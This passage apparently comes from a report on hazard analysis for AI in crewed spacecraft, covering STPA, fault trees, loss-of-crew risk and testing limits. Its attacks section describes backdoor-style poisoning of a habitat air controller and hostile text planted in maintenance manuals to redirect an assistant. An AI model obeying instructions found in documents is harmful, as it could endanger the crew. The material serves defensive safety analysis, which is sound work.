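Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe a similar case in the *STPA Handbook*, in which batteries malfunctioned on two airliners within two weeks in 2013. A system to clear smoke from the cabin should have opened certain valves, but the battery malfunction had also shut down the unit that powered it. Morris and Massie conclude from their own work that, as a general rule, a supporting system such as electrical power should be analysed through all the functions that rely on it.

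Giving the habitat's alarm its own battery is a cheap remedy. The alarm then no longer depends on P, and every remaining route to the accident needs at least two events. The next section calculates how much this lowers the probability of the accident, which depends on common causes.

A fault tree can also make events look more independent than they are. In the habitat, the crew are the backup, and carbon dioxide affects them. According to NASA, recent studies on Earth found no loss of mental performance at the levels now usual on spacecraft, but much higher levels do impair thinking. In 1976, the Soyuz 23 capsule came down in a freezing lake and its crew had to close the ventilation to keep water out. Rescuers found the two cosmonauts alive but incapacitated by carbon dioxide. If the alarm in the habitat sounds late enough, the carbon dioxide itself makes L more likely.

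Event C is the controller wrongly switching the equipment off. The tree includes this event but doesn't help analysts work out why it would happen. Morris and Massie regard fault trees as a way to analyse hazards already identified, although they accept that a skilled analyst can discover new ones by drawing a tree.

### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to analyse how accidents can happen even when nothing breaks. It treats safety as a control problem, in which accidents happen because a person or a computer gives an unsafe command, or because a safe command does not take effect.

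Leveson and Thomas illustrate this with Mars Polar Lander, an uncrewed spacecraft lost in 1999. The most likely explanation is that sensors on its legs produced false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected these signals, but nobody had put them in the software's requirements. The software treated them as a touchdown and shut off the engines 40 metres above the ground. The sensors and the software both worked as specified. A diagram from INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, likewise separates scenarios that are unreliable but safe from those that are reliable but unsafe. STPA is the only method the diagram shows for finding the second group.

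The analyst begins with the losses to prevent. In the habitat they are the death or injury of an astronaut and the loss of the mission. Next come the hazards that could lead to them:

- H-1: The crew breathe air with more than 3 mmHg of carbon dioxide. This is slightly stricter than NASA's one-hour average.
- H-2: The habitat has too little electricity for its other vital equipment.

Hazards in STPA must be states of the whole system. "The sensor sticks" does not qualify because it is only one possible cause of a hazard, and starting from it would limit the search to broken parts. Inverting each hazard gives a constraint, such as "carbon dioxide must stay at or below 3 mmHg in all the air the crew breathe". The list also needs H-2, because without it analysts would simply recommend that the controller never shed power, which might make the crew less likely to suffocate but more likely to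 freeze.

The second step is to draw the control structure, which shows who commands what and what information comes back. Mission control sets the power plan and advises the crew. The crew set limits and can override the controller. The controller commands the fan, the valves and the power switch. A separate program, the power manager, divides electricity among all the equipment, including the fans that mix the cabin air. Information returns through sensors, displays and radio.

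Drawing the structure already shows that the crew have no display showing when the controller has switched off the carbon dioxide removal equipment. They can see the carbon dioxide level, but would have to infer the shutdown from its rise.

In the third step, the analyst considers four ways each command could be unsafe. The table lists them for the command to shed power.

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
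|---|---|---|
| Not given | The controller leaves removal running when the batteries are about to fall below what heating needs | H-2 |
| Given | The controller sheds power for half an hour while two astronauts exercise hard | H-1 |
| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | The controller sheds power before a full bed has released its carbon dioxide, so removal restarts with no fresh bed | H-1 |
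| Stopped too soon or held too long | The controller keeps removal off through an eight-hour sleep | H-1 |

Every entry includes a context because shedding power is unsafe only in some situations. By NASA's figures, an astronaut exercising hard produces about seven times as much carbon dioxide as one doing ordinary work. Half an hour without carbon dioxide removal raises the gas's partial pressure in the cabin from 2 to 2.9 mmHg if one person is exercising, which is acceptable, but to 3.4 mmHg if two are.

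The fourth step looks for reasons. Take the last entry in the table, where removal stays off all night. An analyst might come up with these scenarios:

- The developers took their target from an old requirement. NASA's *Carbon Dioxide (CO2)* (2023) notes that earlier rules accepted 3.8 to 7.5 mmHg. A controller that earned full reward at 5 mmHg in training has learned that a long night without removal is fine.
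- The sensor hangs next to a fan in the main cabin. It correctly reports 2.5 mmHg there, while the air in the sleeping compartments is far worse.
- The power manager slows the mixing fans at night to save electricity. The controller sheds power from removal for the same reason. Either action might be harmless alone, but together they leave the sleepers in still air with nothing cleaning it.
- The controller does order a restart, but an astronaut left the equipment in manual mode after maintenance, so the order has no effect.

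No component has failed in any of these scenarios, so the failure modes analysis does not list them. The fault tree includes the first three within box C but does not show them separately.

Finally, the analyst turns the scenarios into constraints on the design. Removal must restart automatically after 30 minutes, and the controller must not shed power while more than one person is exercising. Each sleeping compartment needs a sensor, and the alarm must not rely on the readings the controller uses. The power manager must keep the mixing fans running whenever removal is off. The crew's display must show that removal is off and when it will restart, and the crew must be able to turn it back on with one action. Simple run-time monitors outside the learned controller can enforce several of these constraints.

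Leveson and Thomas claim that, in every comparison so far, STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, at lower cost. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), which applies STPA to a robot that helps with breast imaging, reports that people often consider it a superset of the older methods. Leveson and Thomas's claim deserves some caution because they developed and teach the method, and their evidence is largely presentations at their own workshops.

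STPA also has gaps. Leveson and Thomas point out that a control structure does not usually show which units are close together, so a fire that spreads from one unit to its neighbour is easy to miss. A part-by-part analysis is more likely than STPA to reveal that dust from the absorbent beds can jam a valve. STPA also gives a programme manager no estimate of how likely any scenario is. A careful team would therefore use all three methods.

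### How AI components fail

The table below lists eight ways AI on a crewed spacecraft can go wrong. Most rows concern the cabin-air controller, but the row on invented facts concerns a language-model assistant that helps the crew maintain the equipment.

| Failure mode | Mechanism | Effect on the crew | Warning sign | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar inputs | Conditions differ from the training data, such as eight people aboard instead of four | Removal is too weak and the air worsens | Crew size, pressure or humidity outside the tested range | Fixed software takes over outside that range |
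| Wrong but confident output | The model's confidence score does not track its accuracy | Crew trust a false all-clear | A simple calculation or separate sensor disagrees | A check that does not use the model |
| Badly chosen objective | Training rewards saved power too much, or uses an outdated limit | Headaches and poor sleep, or worse | Long shutdowns, with levels always close to the limit | Fixed limits outside the model, and a safety review of the objective |
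| Sensor faults | A sensor drifts, sticks or sits in the wrong place | Controller under-cleans the air and the alarm may stay silent | Reading does not rise when people exercise | Several sensors of different types in different places |
| Radiation-induced memory errors | A particle flips a bit in the model's stored numbers | Anything from no effect to erratic commands | Stored numbers fail an integrity check, or computers disagree | Error-correcting memory and a protected copy to reload |
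| Invented facts | A language model produces plausible text with no source behind it | Crew turn the wrong valve or skip a step | No matching page in the approved procedure | Show the original page beside the answer |
| Model updates | A new version behaves differently in cases the old one handled | Crew's experience of the system misleads them | Answers change on a fixed set of test cases | Repeat the full tests and keep the old version on board |
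| Unclear handover to the crew | The controller stops acting and nobody realises they must take over | Nobody is running the equipment | A mode change that no person has acknowledged | Keep removal running until someone accepts control |

Only sensor faults and memory errors involve malfunctioning hardware. In most other rows, the model does what it learned in training. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI* (2025) makes the general point that an AI system can operate exactly as trained and still create a hazard.

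As with Orion's four flight computers, running several copies of the model protects against a flipped bit but not against a badly chosen objective, which every copy shares. An update also changes every copy at once, so a faulty update is a common-cause failure.

The warning signs in the table come from outside the model wherever possible. A model may give a confident answer to an unfamiliar input, so two rows of the table can apply at once. The model's own confidence is then the least useful thing to check. The crew's expected carbon dioxide output is a better check, because anyone can calculate it from the number of people on board and their activity.

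### Deliberate attacks

An attacker might want the removal equipment to stay off. Leveson and Thomas note that the control structure and the analysis of unsafe commands are the same for safety and security. The scenarios differ because an attacker can make failures happen together. In the fault tree, an intruder who controls the data network could send false low readings to both the controller and the alarm, causing a wrong shutdown (C) and a silent alarm (A) at the same time.

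A security analyst begins by listing the assets, or things worth protecting. Breathable air comes first, followed by what it depends on: the controller's model, its training data, the link that carries commands and the crew's maintenance procedures. The crew's medical data may also be an asset, although losing it would not endanger the air. The analyst then looks for entry points and considers what access an attacker would need to use each one.

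| Attack | Entry point | Access the attacker needs | Effect in the habitat | Main defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | Data or simulator used before launch | Ability to change files at the developer or a supplier | Controller passes its tests but sheds power in a situation the attacker chose | Records of where data came from, tests by a separate team, limits outside the model |
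| Tampered model or update | Downloaded model, or software sent from Earth | Control of the model's source or of the upload process | All copies of the controller change at once | Digital signatures, security scans, an old version on board |
| False sensor data | Network between the sensors and the controller | Control of a device on that network | Controller and display both indicate clean air | Authenticated readings, and an alarm with its own sensor off the network |
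| Hostile text in documents | Manuals, messages and reports that an assistant reads | Ability to get text into the library, perhaps through a contractor | Assistant recommends a harmful maintenance step | Approved documents only, and no power for the assistant to issue commands |

Poisoned training data is hard to catch by testing alone, since the attacker can choose a trigger that testers are unlikely to try. The 30-minute limit from the STPA still helps, because it is outside the model and applies whatever the reason for the shutdown. Attackers can also put hostile text in documents that a language model reads, which doesn't require physical access to the spacecraft. The model receives its instructions and these documents as one stream of text, so it may treat a sentence in a manual as an order.

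Public catalogues of attack techniques give analysts a starting point. SPARTA, from The Aerospace Corporation, covers attacks on spacecraft. It organises techniques by stage, from early reconnaissance through first access to final impact, and links each one to countermeasures like authenticating commands. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a similar catalogue of attacks on AI, such as poisoned data, tampered models and hostile prompts. ATLAS also includes case studies of real incidents and research demonstrations.

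The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) updated its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning in 2025. The taxonomy sorts attacks by when they happen (during training or after deployment), what the attacker wants, and what the attacker knows and can access. For models that classify or predict, the main categories are evasion (inputs designed to cause an error), poisoning and attacks on privacy. For generative models, NIST adds attacks through the supply chain and prompts.

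An attacker might plant a false page in the habitat's maintenance manual. SPARTA helps the analyst trace how the page could travel from a contractor's network to the spacecraft, and ATLAS covers how it could redirect the assistant. NIST's term for this is an indirect prompt injection, here intended to violate the system's integrity. The catalogues don't cover whether the crew would then run short of clean air. That depends on what the assistant is allowed to do and what would stop it, so the analyst has to go back to the control structure.

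NIST also warns that the known defences against many of these attacks have serious limits. A designer should therefore assume that a hostile document will sometimes get through, and limit the harm a deceived assistant can do. A later section reports how often such attacks succeed in tests.

### Published analyses of AI systems

Few teams have published an analysis of this kind for AI in a space organisation. Crombie and Byrne (2023) describe one from The Aerospace Corporation in *Application of Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to the Mission Assurance*. The analysis covered a company tool that searched managers' weekly reports for problems affecting several customers. One language model picked out paragraphs with a negative tone. A second compared them across customers and flagged those with a similarity of 65% or more for human review.

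The analysts drew 13 control structures for this fairly modest tool. They found 69 scenarios that involved unsafe control actions and 86 other scenarios, and proposed over 100 mitigations. Some concerned the models, such as choosing suitable training data, monitoring the inputs and scanning open-source models for hidden malicious code. Many others concerned people and procedures. For example, managers might leave bad news out of their reports, and then no model could find it, so the analysts proposed giving managers clearer guidance.

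Similarly, if astronauts in the habitat don't report their headaches, software that looks for early signs of bad air will have less data. But Crombie and Byrne do not report how many of the mitigations the company adopted, or whether the tool then missed fewer problems. They show that the method produces a long list of plausible suggestions for an AI system, but not that it makes the system safer. They also began to analyse a proposed system for finding faint objects in infrared images, and concluded that analysts need more worked examples from space.

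In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) combined analysis with testing on a simulated delivery drone. The drone's controller had learned by trial and error, much like the one in the habitat, so nobody could inspect it command by command. Instead, they divided the mission into phases (take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing) and looked for unsafe actions in each. They then disturbed the simulation to see when those actions occurred. Their results for avoiding a tree were as follows.

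| Wind speed (metres per second) | Successful flights |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
| 9 | 55% |
| 18 | 40% |

Most of the failures came from steering too weakly or too strongly. Even in still air, where every flight succeeded, the drone sometimes came closer to the tree than the required 0.25 metres. Counting only successful flights would not have revealed this. Similarly, a controller in the habitat might keep the cabin average below 3 mmHg on every test day while one compartment rises above that level.

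Senczyszyn and colleagues concluded that the drone was safe to deploy in winds up to 4.5 metres per second, with obstacles like those in training. That standard would be far too low for a crew. The tests appear to have used about 20 flights for each condition, so a 95% success rate means one failure in 20. Even if all 20 flights succeeded, the true failure rate could be as high as almost 14%, at 95% confidence. The researchers planned to retrain the drone in stronger winds but did not report the results, so it is still unclear whether the analysis led to a better controller.

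Another approach, taken by a team with support from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, was to assume that a neural network might misbehave and analyse the safety system around it. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes this as the first use of STPA on a neural-network controller with such a safety system. The team analysed a full-size aircraft and produced safety requirements for the safety system and a list of common-cause scenarios. They used these in a structured argument that the aircraft would be safe to test.

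Other researchers have concentrated on the point where information passes between a person and a machine. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, begin by drawing the activities of both side by side and marking every exchange. They apply a general list of failures to each exchange, adapt it to the case, and trace the causes and consequences through the diagram. For the machine's output, they suggest six questions:

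- Accuracy: How likely is an acceptable response?
- Bias: Do the unacceptable responses follow a pattern?
- Variability: Does the same input always give the same response?
- Stability: Does a small change in the input cause a large change in the output?
- Uncertainty: Does the system take account of doubtful inputs and report its own doubt?
- Robustness: Does performance fall off gradually near the edge of the conditions it was designed for?

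One hypothetical example is an air traffic control assistant that recommends an order for landing aircraft. If controllers cannot understand a recommendation in time, they may learn to ignore the assistant even when it is right, or they may accept its recommendations without understanding them, which is a form of automation bias. Because both reactions have the same cause, training controllers to trust the assistant more would stop them ignoring it but worsen the automation bias.

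In the habitat, asking about stability reveals a problem that the earlier analyses missed. Suppose the controller only advises the crew, and recommends shedding power whenever carbon dioxide is below 2 mmHg. If the level hovers around 2 mmHg, the advice may change every few minutes and the crew will soon stop reading it. Using two separate thresholds solves this. The controller recommends shedding power below 1.8 mmHg and restoring it above 2.2 mmHg. Larwood and colleagues have not tested their method with real operators, and they do not present it as exhaustive.

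The clearest sign that STPA helps in practice comes from outside both AI and spaceflight. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers spent five months, part-time, applying STPA to the reliability of a service. They found defects whose early discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This judgement was made in hindsight, but it is still better evidence than a count of scenarios because it connects the analysis to real incidents.

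### Missing scenarios and differences between analysts

No analyst can show that a list of scenarios is complete. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may miss rare cases and that a simulator may leave out something that matters in reality. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) offers a more formal way to construct scenarios, partly so that reviewers can check for gaps. This method can reveal a missing scenario within the control structure, but the structure itself may be incomplete. If the analyst of the habitat had left out the power manager, the scenario with the slowed fans might never have come up.

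The results also depend on who does the work. In *Towards Computational Functional Hazard Assessment (CFHA)*, Mbaye, Hulse and colleagues, most of them at NASA's Ames Research Center, studied a related method that aircraft makers use early in design. They found that different experts often derive different functions for the same aircraft, and that the official guidance contains little on how to identify them. The problem is worse for new technology, because few people have relevant experience. A poor early analysis can lead to the wrong safety requirements, and an aircraft may then pass rigorous tests against those requirements and still be unsafe. The paper also treats how STPA should fit with the traditional process as an open question.

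Morris and Massie think that choosing the analysts is the most important decision. They warn of three errors: reporting a risk that does not exist, missing one that does, and solving the wrong problem. Their example of the third is a team that studies the reliability of the parts when it should be studying the safety of the whole system. Such a team may do excellent work and still come away with false confidence.

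Two teams that list scenarios separately can roughly estimate how many they have both missed. Suppose one finds 30 scenarios and the other 24, with 18 on both lists. The second team found 60% of the first team's scenarios. If it also found 60% of all scenarios, the total is 24 ÷ 0.6 = 40. Together the teams have found 36, so about four remain. This assumes that the teams overlook scenarios independently. Engineers with the same training and diagrams tend to overlook the same ones, so the number remaining is probably higher.

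An analysis can also go out of date. The 30-minute limit on shedding power was calculated for four people. If a relief crew arrives and eight people share the habitat for a week, half an hour without carbon dioxide removal could raise the gas's partial pressure from 2 to about 3.3 mmHg, even if only one of them is exercising. This could happen with every part working and the limit still in force.

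## Calculating whether automation or a human backup lowers the risk

A fault tree shows which combinations of failures would harm a crew, but not how likely they are. Probabilistic risk assessment estimates those likelihoods. Analysts list the events that could start an accident and follow each one forward, considering at every step whether the next protection works or fails. They multiply the probabilities along each path, then add the results for all the paths that end in a crew death. The total is the mission's estimated loss-of-crew probability.

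The habitat with the learned air controller makes a small example. These probabilities, for one mission, are hypothetical.

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide removal equipment breaks (S) | 0.01 |
| Learned controller wrongly switches it off (C) | 0.01 |
| Shared power line fails (P) | 0.001 |
| Alarm breaks (A) | 0.001 |
| Crew miss or misread the warning (L) | 0.01 |

Carbon dioxide reaches a dangerous level if the power line fails, or if removal stops for another reason and the warning also fails. If the events are independent, the probability is about

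$$P + (S + C)(A + L) = 0.001 + 0.02 \times 0.011 = 0.00122$$

or 1 in 820. The power line accounts for four-fifths of this, although it is one of the least likely parts to fail. If the alarm has its own battery, a power failure only stops the removal equipment, and the probability falls to (S + C + P)(A + L) = 0.021 × 0.011, or about 1 in 4,300.

Nobody knows such probabilities exactly, so analysts give each one a range, called an uncertainty distribution. Hodson, Loveless and colleagues explain in *Failure-Tolerant Avionics for Crewed Space Systems* (2024) that NASA assigns more uncertainty to very low probabilities and to those without operating history. A new learned controller has no such history. If C could be anything from 0.001 to 0.1, the risk for the habitat with the battery ranges from about 1 in 7,600 to 1 in 820. The upper end is as high as the risk for the design without the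 battery.

### NASA's loss-of-crew limits

NASA sets a safety threshold, which is the minimum tolerable level of safety for a given mission, and a safety goal, which is a long-term target for missions that fly repeatedly. For the capsules that take astronauts to the space station, the best-known limit is a 1 in 270 chance of losing the crew. It covers a 210-day mission, including launch and re-entry, according to *NASA Expects Commercial Crew Providers to Achieve Safety Requirements*.

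NASA's *ISS Crew Transportation and Services Requirements Document* (2017) sets a different limit for the whole mission, 1 in 200. That limit applies to the spacecraft's design alone, without precautions taken at the station, such as heat shield inspections. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Safety Panel Reiterates Need for Constancy of Purpose* explains that the 1 in 270 figure includes those precautions. The two numbers are therefore compatible.

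| What the figure covers | Probability of losing the crew |
|---|---|
| Space shuttle, estimate at retirement in 2011 | 1 in 90 |
| Station capsule, whole mission, design alone | 1 in 200 |
| Orion's first crewed flight, early design guidance | 1 in 240 |
| Station capsule, whole mission, with precautions in orbit | 1 in 270 |
| Station capsule, ascent and entry combined | 1 in 500 |

The shuttle estimate comes from SpaceNews, and the Orion guidance comes from industry officials quoted in Fox Business' *NASA's Latest Capsules Expected to Pose Greater Risks Transporting Astronauts*.

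A capsule that barely met the limits would have a risk of 0.005 from its design alone, with 0.002 from ascent and entry and 0.003, more than half, from the time in orbit. A NASA official told Boing Boing (2011) that the orbital risk comes mainly from micrometeorites and orbital debris, which can damage the heat shield during the months at the station. Inspection would lower the total to 0.0037. Better landing software could not reduce the debris risk, whether a human or a computer was flying.

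### Why a calculated probability is not proof

The limits apply to the mean of an uncertainty distribution, which can be very wide. A member of NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel gave an example in which the calculated risk was 1 in 300 but could range from 1 in 140 to 1 in 1,200 (NASASpaceflight, *ASAP still has concerns over Commercial Crew LOC risks*, 2017). The 1 in 270 limit is within that range, so the calculation could not show whether the spacecraft met it. Someone at the same meeting said that using the estimate as an absolute measure of safety was "probably a misuse".

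Early estimates have also been too optimistic. Managers of Ares I, a crew rocket NASA later cancelled, claimed a risk of 1 in 1,000 before revising it to 1 in several hundred. For the station capsules, the panel doubted that either Boeing or SpaceX would achieve 1 in 500 for ascent and entry. Both companies later said they believed they met the 1 in 270 requirement, according to *Commercial Crew Providers Believe They Now Meet NASA Safety Requirements*.

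NASA's human-rating standard requires spacecraft to meet probability limits with a specified certainty, but says that meeting them is only part of the case for safety. Managers must also consider which hazards contribute most of the risk, what controls them, and whether the crew's means of survival would work in time. They need a specific justification for flight phases with no backup or abort.

One reason for this caution is that the total risk includes only the scenarios analysts have listed. If nobody considers that a power manager might slow the habitat's fans at night, the calculated risk will be too low, and the uncertainty ranges for the listed events won't correct for the omission.

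The calculations are more reliable for comparing two designs than for estimating the risk of either one, because an error common to both partly cancels out. In the habitat, the separate battery lowers the risk even if every probability in the table is doubled. Engineers cannot count emergency equipment, such as a launch escape system, towards failure tolerance, but they may include the lives it would save in the loss-of-crew estimate.

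### A model of the override

The same arithmetic can show whether a lander is safer with an override. Let a be the probability that the automation fails in a way that would destroy the lander. If it fails this way, the crew take over and land safely with probability r. When the automation is working, the crew may still misread the landing, take over and crash, with probability w.

Without an override, the risk is simply a. With one, the crew die if the automation fails and they do not recover, or if it works and they wreck the landing:

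$$R_{override} = a(1-r) + (1-a)w$$

Both cases below are hypothetical.

| | Less reliable automation | More reliable automation |
|---|---|---|
| Automation fails dangerously (a) | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Crew recover (r) | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Crew wreck a sound landing (w) | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Risk without override | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Risk with override | about 0.004 | about 0.0015 |

With the less reliable automation, the override cuts the risk by 60%. With the more reliable automation, it raises the risk by half. An override lowers the risk only if

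$$ar > (1-a)w$$

which means that the crew must save more landings than they spoil. Out of a million landings with the more reliable automation, they would save 500 and wreck 999. Even a crew that recovered from every failure would save only 1,000 landings and so barely break even. To make the override worthwhile, the designers would do better to reduce w to below about 0.0005 than to improve r.

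A crew that takes over at the first doubtful reading will rescue more failing landings but also spoil more sound ones. Requiring confirmation from a separate instrument reduces mistaken takeovers, but takes seconds that the crew may need in a real emergency. Better displays and training may help crews rescue more failing landings while spoiling fewer sound ones.

### What the override model omits

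The model uses a single value for r, but r varies with the cause of the failure. Suppose half of the dangerous failures are bad guidance, from which the crew recover 90% of the time, and the other half are computer crashes that also disable the manual controls. Then r is 0.45. With a at 0.01 and w at 0.001, the risk with an override is about 0.0065, not 0.004. Dust that hides the ground from both the lander's cameras and the pilot would have a similar effect.

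The crew can also abort and return to orbit instead of landing by hand. A mistaken abort may lose the mission without killing anyone, so it is much less harmful than a mistaken landing. However, the model leaves out the risk of faults in the manual controls' own equipment. It also treats r as constant as the automation improves, but astronauts who rarely see a failure may become slower to recognise one. A later section covers measured takeover performance.

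Uncertainty about the automation generally favours an override. Suppose engineers think a new lander's a is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.001. Without an override, they should use the average, 0.0055, as the risk. If r is 0.5 and w is 0.001, an override lowers the risk to about 0.0037, because it reduces the risk more if a is 0.01 than it increases the risk if a is 0.001. In the dispute over landing Starship, SpaceX and NASA could accept the same formula and still disagree because they estimate a differently.

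The model also works for an automatic backup, if engineers know how often it notices a failure and how often it wrongly takes over from a healthy computer. According to Hodson and colleagues, analysts typically assume that a computer's built-in self-tests and watchdog timers, which look for signs that it has stopped working properly, catch fewer than half of failures. In the comparison they give for a pair of computers, predicted reliability over a year was 62% higher when the calculation assumed the backup would notice every failure than when it allowed for missed failures. False alarms matter too, because they can shut down healthy computers until no spares remain. An argument that people are unreliable backups is therefore incomplete without these figures for the machine that would replace them.

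### Common-cause failure

If each of two computer channels fails with probability 0.001, and they fail independently, both fail with probability 0.000001. But a shared power supply or the same software error could stop both. The beta-factor model is a simple way to account for this. If q is the probability that one channel fails, and β is the fraction of its failures that come from a cause shared with the other channel, then

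$$P_{both} \approx \beta q + \big[(1-\beta)q\big]^2$$

With q at 0.001 and β at 0.1, shared causes contribute 0.0001 to the pair's failure probability, and independent failures contribute less than 0.000001. The pair is therefore about 100 times more likely to fail than if the two channels failed independently. Adding a third identical channel would hardly help, since a shared cause would stop that one too. Reducing β to 0.01, for example by using separate power lines and different software, would cut the risk to about 0.00001.

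Hodson and colleagues list four sources of common-cause failure: shared software, shared hardware designs, shared physical space and shared external resources such as power. Software can be shared in less obvious ways, such as when two different programs are built with the same compiler.

Copies of one trained model tend to make the same mistakes, so β is close to 1 for learned errors, such as a landing-site detector mistaking dark boulders for shadows. At β = 0.95, adding a second copy reduces the probability of a dangerous error only from 0.001 to 0.00095. Comparing the copies' outputs does not reveal a shared error either, because the outputs match.

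The same copies can have a low β for hardware faults, such as a radiation hit on one computer. A second model with a different design, trained on different data, might share fewer of the first model's errors. But the errors may still coincide if both sets of data came from the same simulator and it renders boulders poorly.

Common causes also limit the benefit of the habitat's new battery. Suppose a fault in the data network could both stop the removal equipment and silence the alarm, with probability 0.0005. When this is added to the earlier figures, the battery reduces the risk by a little over half, from about 0.0017 to 0.0007, compared with four-fifths without the shared fault.

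### The failure hypothesis

NASA expects designers of crewed avionics (the spacecraft's computers, networks and sensor connections) to write down which failures the system must survive. This failure hypothesis divides all possible failures into those the system can tolerate and those it cannot, according to NASA's *Key Considerations When Developing Avionics for Safety-Critical Systems* (2024). The table applies NASA's main categories to a hypothetical learned landing-site detector.

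| Failure | Example in ordinary avionics | Example in a learned detector |
|---|---|---|
| Missing data | Altimeter stops sending readings | Detector finds no site on suitable ground |
| Wrong data that look valid | Altimeter sends a plausible but false height | Detector marks a boulder field as flat |
| Action without its preconditions | Computer fires escape motors in normal flight | False hazard warning triggers an abort |
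| Data at the wrong time | Reading arrives too late to use | Detector takes too long on a cluttered image |
| Different data for different receivers | Only some computers receive a message | Copies see slightly different images and choose different sites |

Designers must also state how many components can fail, whether failures can happen at the same time, and how long they last. Components that one fault could disable together form a fault containment region. If a function must survive one failure, its components have to be in at least two such regions.

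Hodson and colleagues give the example of three laser altimeters. The flight computers exchange all three readings, make sure they have the same data, and use the middle value. If the altimeters read 100, 102 and 5 metres, the computers use 100. A single false reading can't move the result outside the range of the two good ones.

This method fails if three copies of a learned detector all report that a boulder field is flat, because the middle answer is wrong too. Hodson and colleagues concentrate on physical faults, such as wear and radiation damage, rather than design defects. For a learned component, the failure hypothesis would have to cover errors that occur while all the hardware is working correctly. It would also have to treat all copies of a model as one unit for learned errors, and assume that a wrong answer can look normal. Restarting the computer would not help, because the same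 model would repeat the mistake for as long as the ground looked the same.

It would also have to define the conditions in which the detector is reliable, such as Sun angle and dust level, and specify what takes over outside them. A retrained detector might need a new hypothesis even if the computer stayed the same.

Designers can leave a failure out of the set they protect against, but they must justify the omission. They can show that its consequences are mild enough, or that its consequences and probability together make the risk acceptable. The omitted failure normally still counts in the reliability calculation. When data are scarce, Hodson and colleagues recommend assuming that a high share of failures are severe, for example that 10% of a component's failures produce wrong data instead of no data.

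A low probability would be hard to establish for a learned detector. NASA expects a mathematical proof for the basic algorithms that keep redundant computers synchronized. If an algorithm is too complex to prove, designers may offer simulations or a long flight history instead, but NASA has to agree to this because neither covers every possible input. Flight history counts only if the algorithm is completely unchanged, so by that standard a retrained model could not count its earlier flights. It may be easier to limit the consequences, for instance by having a simpler controller block unsafe commands, which a later section examines.

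### What testing can prove

If a system fails with probability p in each trial, it passes n independent trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure probability that is still plausible at 95% confidence, we set this equal to 0.05:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Showing by testing alone that a risk is below 1 in 270 takes about 808 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the total needed rises to about 1,280. Crew Dragon's 12 crewed missions after certification, even if none lost a crew, would show only that the risk is below about 22%, so the case for the capsule also has to depend on other evidence.

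Simulations can supply thousands of trials, but they show only how often the system fails in the simulator. The trials must also be independent and representative. Running the same easy landing 808 times proves little about a landing in long shadows near the Moon's south pole. If engineers change the software in response to a failure, they must restart the count unless they can show that the earlier trials still apply.

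Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a much stricter target, a failure probability of one in a billion for a 10-hour mission, or one failure in about 10 billion hours. Testing one copy long enough to expect a failure would take over a million years, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

They then asked whether engineers could save time by finding and fixing bugs and projecting the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after programmers fixed the first bug to about 0.0008 after they fixed the sixth. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to fix 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

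Another possible shortcut is to write two versions of a program separately and multiply their failure probabilities. This works only if the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot establish independence at such low failure rates. For example, showing that two versions fail together less than once in a million trials would take about three million trials without a joint failure.

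Bev Littlewood, a software reliability researcher in London, reached a similar conclusion. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, argues that the reliability anyone can claim on scientific grounds is relatively modest. He and Lorenzo Strigini had made a related argument in 1993, using Bayesian statistics, which update an initial belief as evidence arrives. If we start with no preference among possible failure rates, and a system then runs for t hours without failing, the chance that it survives another t hours is

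$$\frac{t}{t+t} = \frac{1}{2}$$

If a system has run perfectly for a thousand hours, that record alone gives only even odds that it will run perfectly for the next thousand. A stronger claim needs other evidence, such as a proof or a good record with similar systems, and the claim then depends mostly on that evidence.

Other researchers have defended measuring software reliability. Schneidewind (1997), in *Reliability Modeling for Safety-Critical Software*, combined reliability predictions with risk analysis and rules for when to stop testing, and argued that the predictions could increase trust in the space shuttle's flight software. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued that measurement is possible in at least one meaningful case, though unlikely to be practical in all of them. He also argued that engineers who follow a standard but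 don't measure reliability when they could may miss chances to reduce risk.

The two sides are closer than they seem, because the number of trials needed depends on the risk target. A risk of 1 in 270 per mission is 3.7 million times higher than one in a billion. Software would be allowed only part of the 1-in-270 risk, but even if landing software were allowed just 1% of it, about 81,000 trials without a failure would be enough, which is impossible in flight but quite practical in simulation.

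Testing time also depends on how often the system acts. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a program handled one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, testing to the one-in-a-billion level would take 1.3 years instead of over a million. An assistant that the crew consult once a day about a medical problem could not be tested that quickly, because a doctor would need more than a tenth of a second to judge whether each answer is right.

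The override model has the same difficulty, because w depends on people. With the more reliable automation, the break-even point is a crew that wrecks 1 in 2,000 sound landings. To show that a crew does better than this, testers would need about 6,000 simulated landings without a fatal takeover. At 20 minutes each, these would take 2,000 hours, and the astronauts would have to believe throughout that the automation might really fail. A computer could simulate 6,000 landings overnight without a crew, so engineers can usually measure the automation's failures in simulation far more precisely than the crew's mistakes.

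## What the spaceflight record shows

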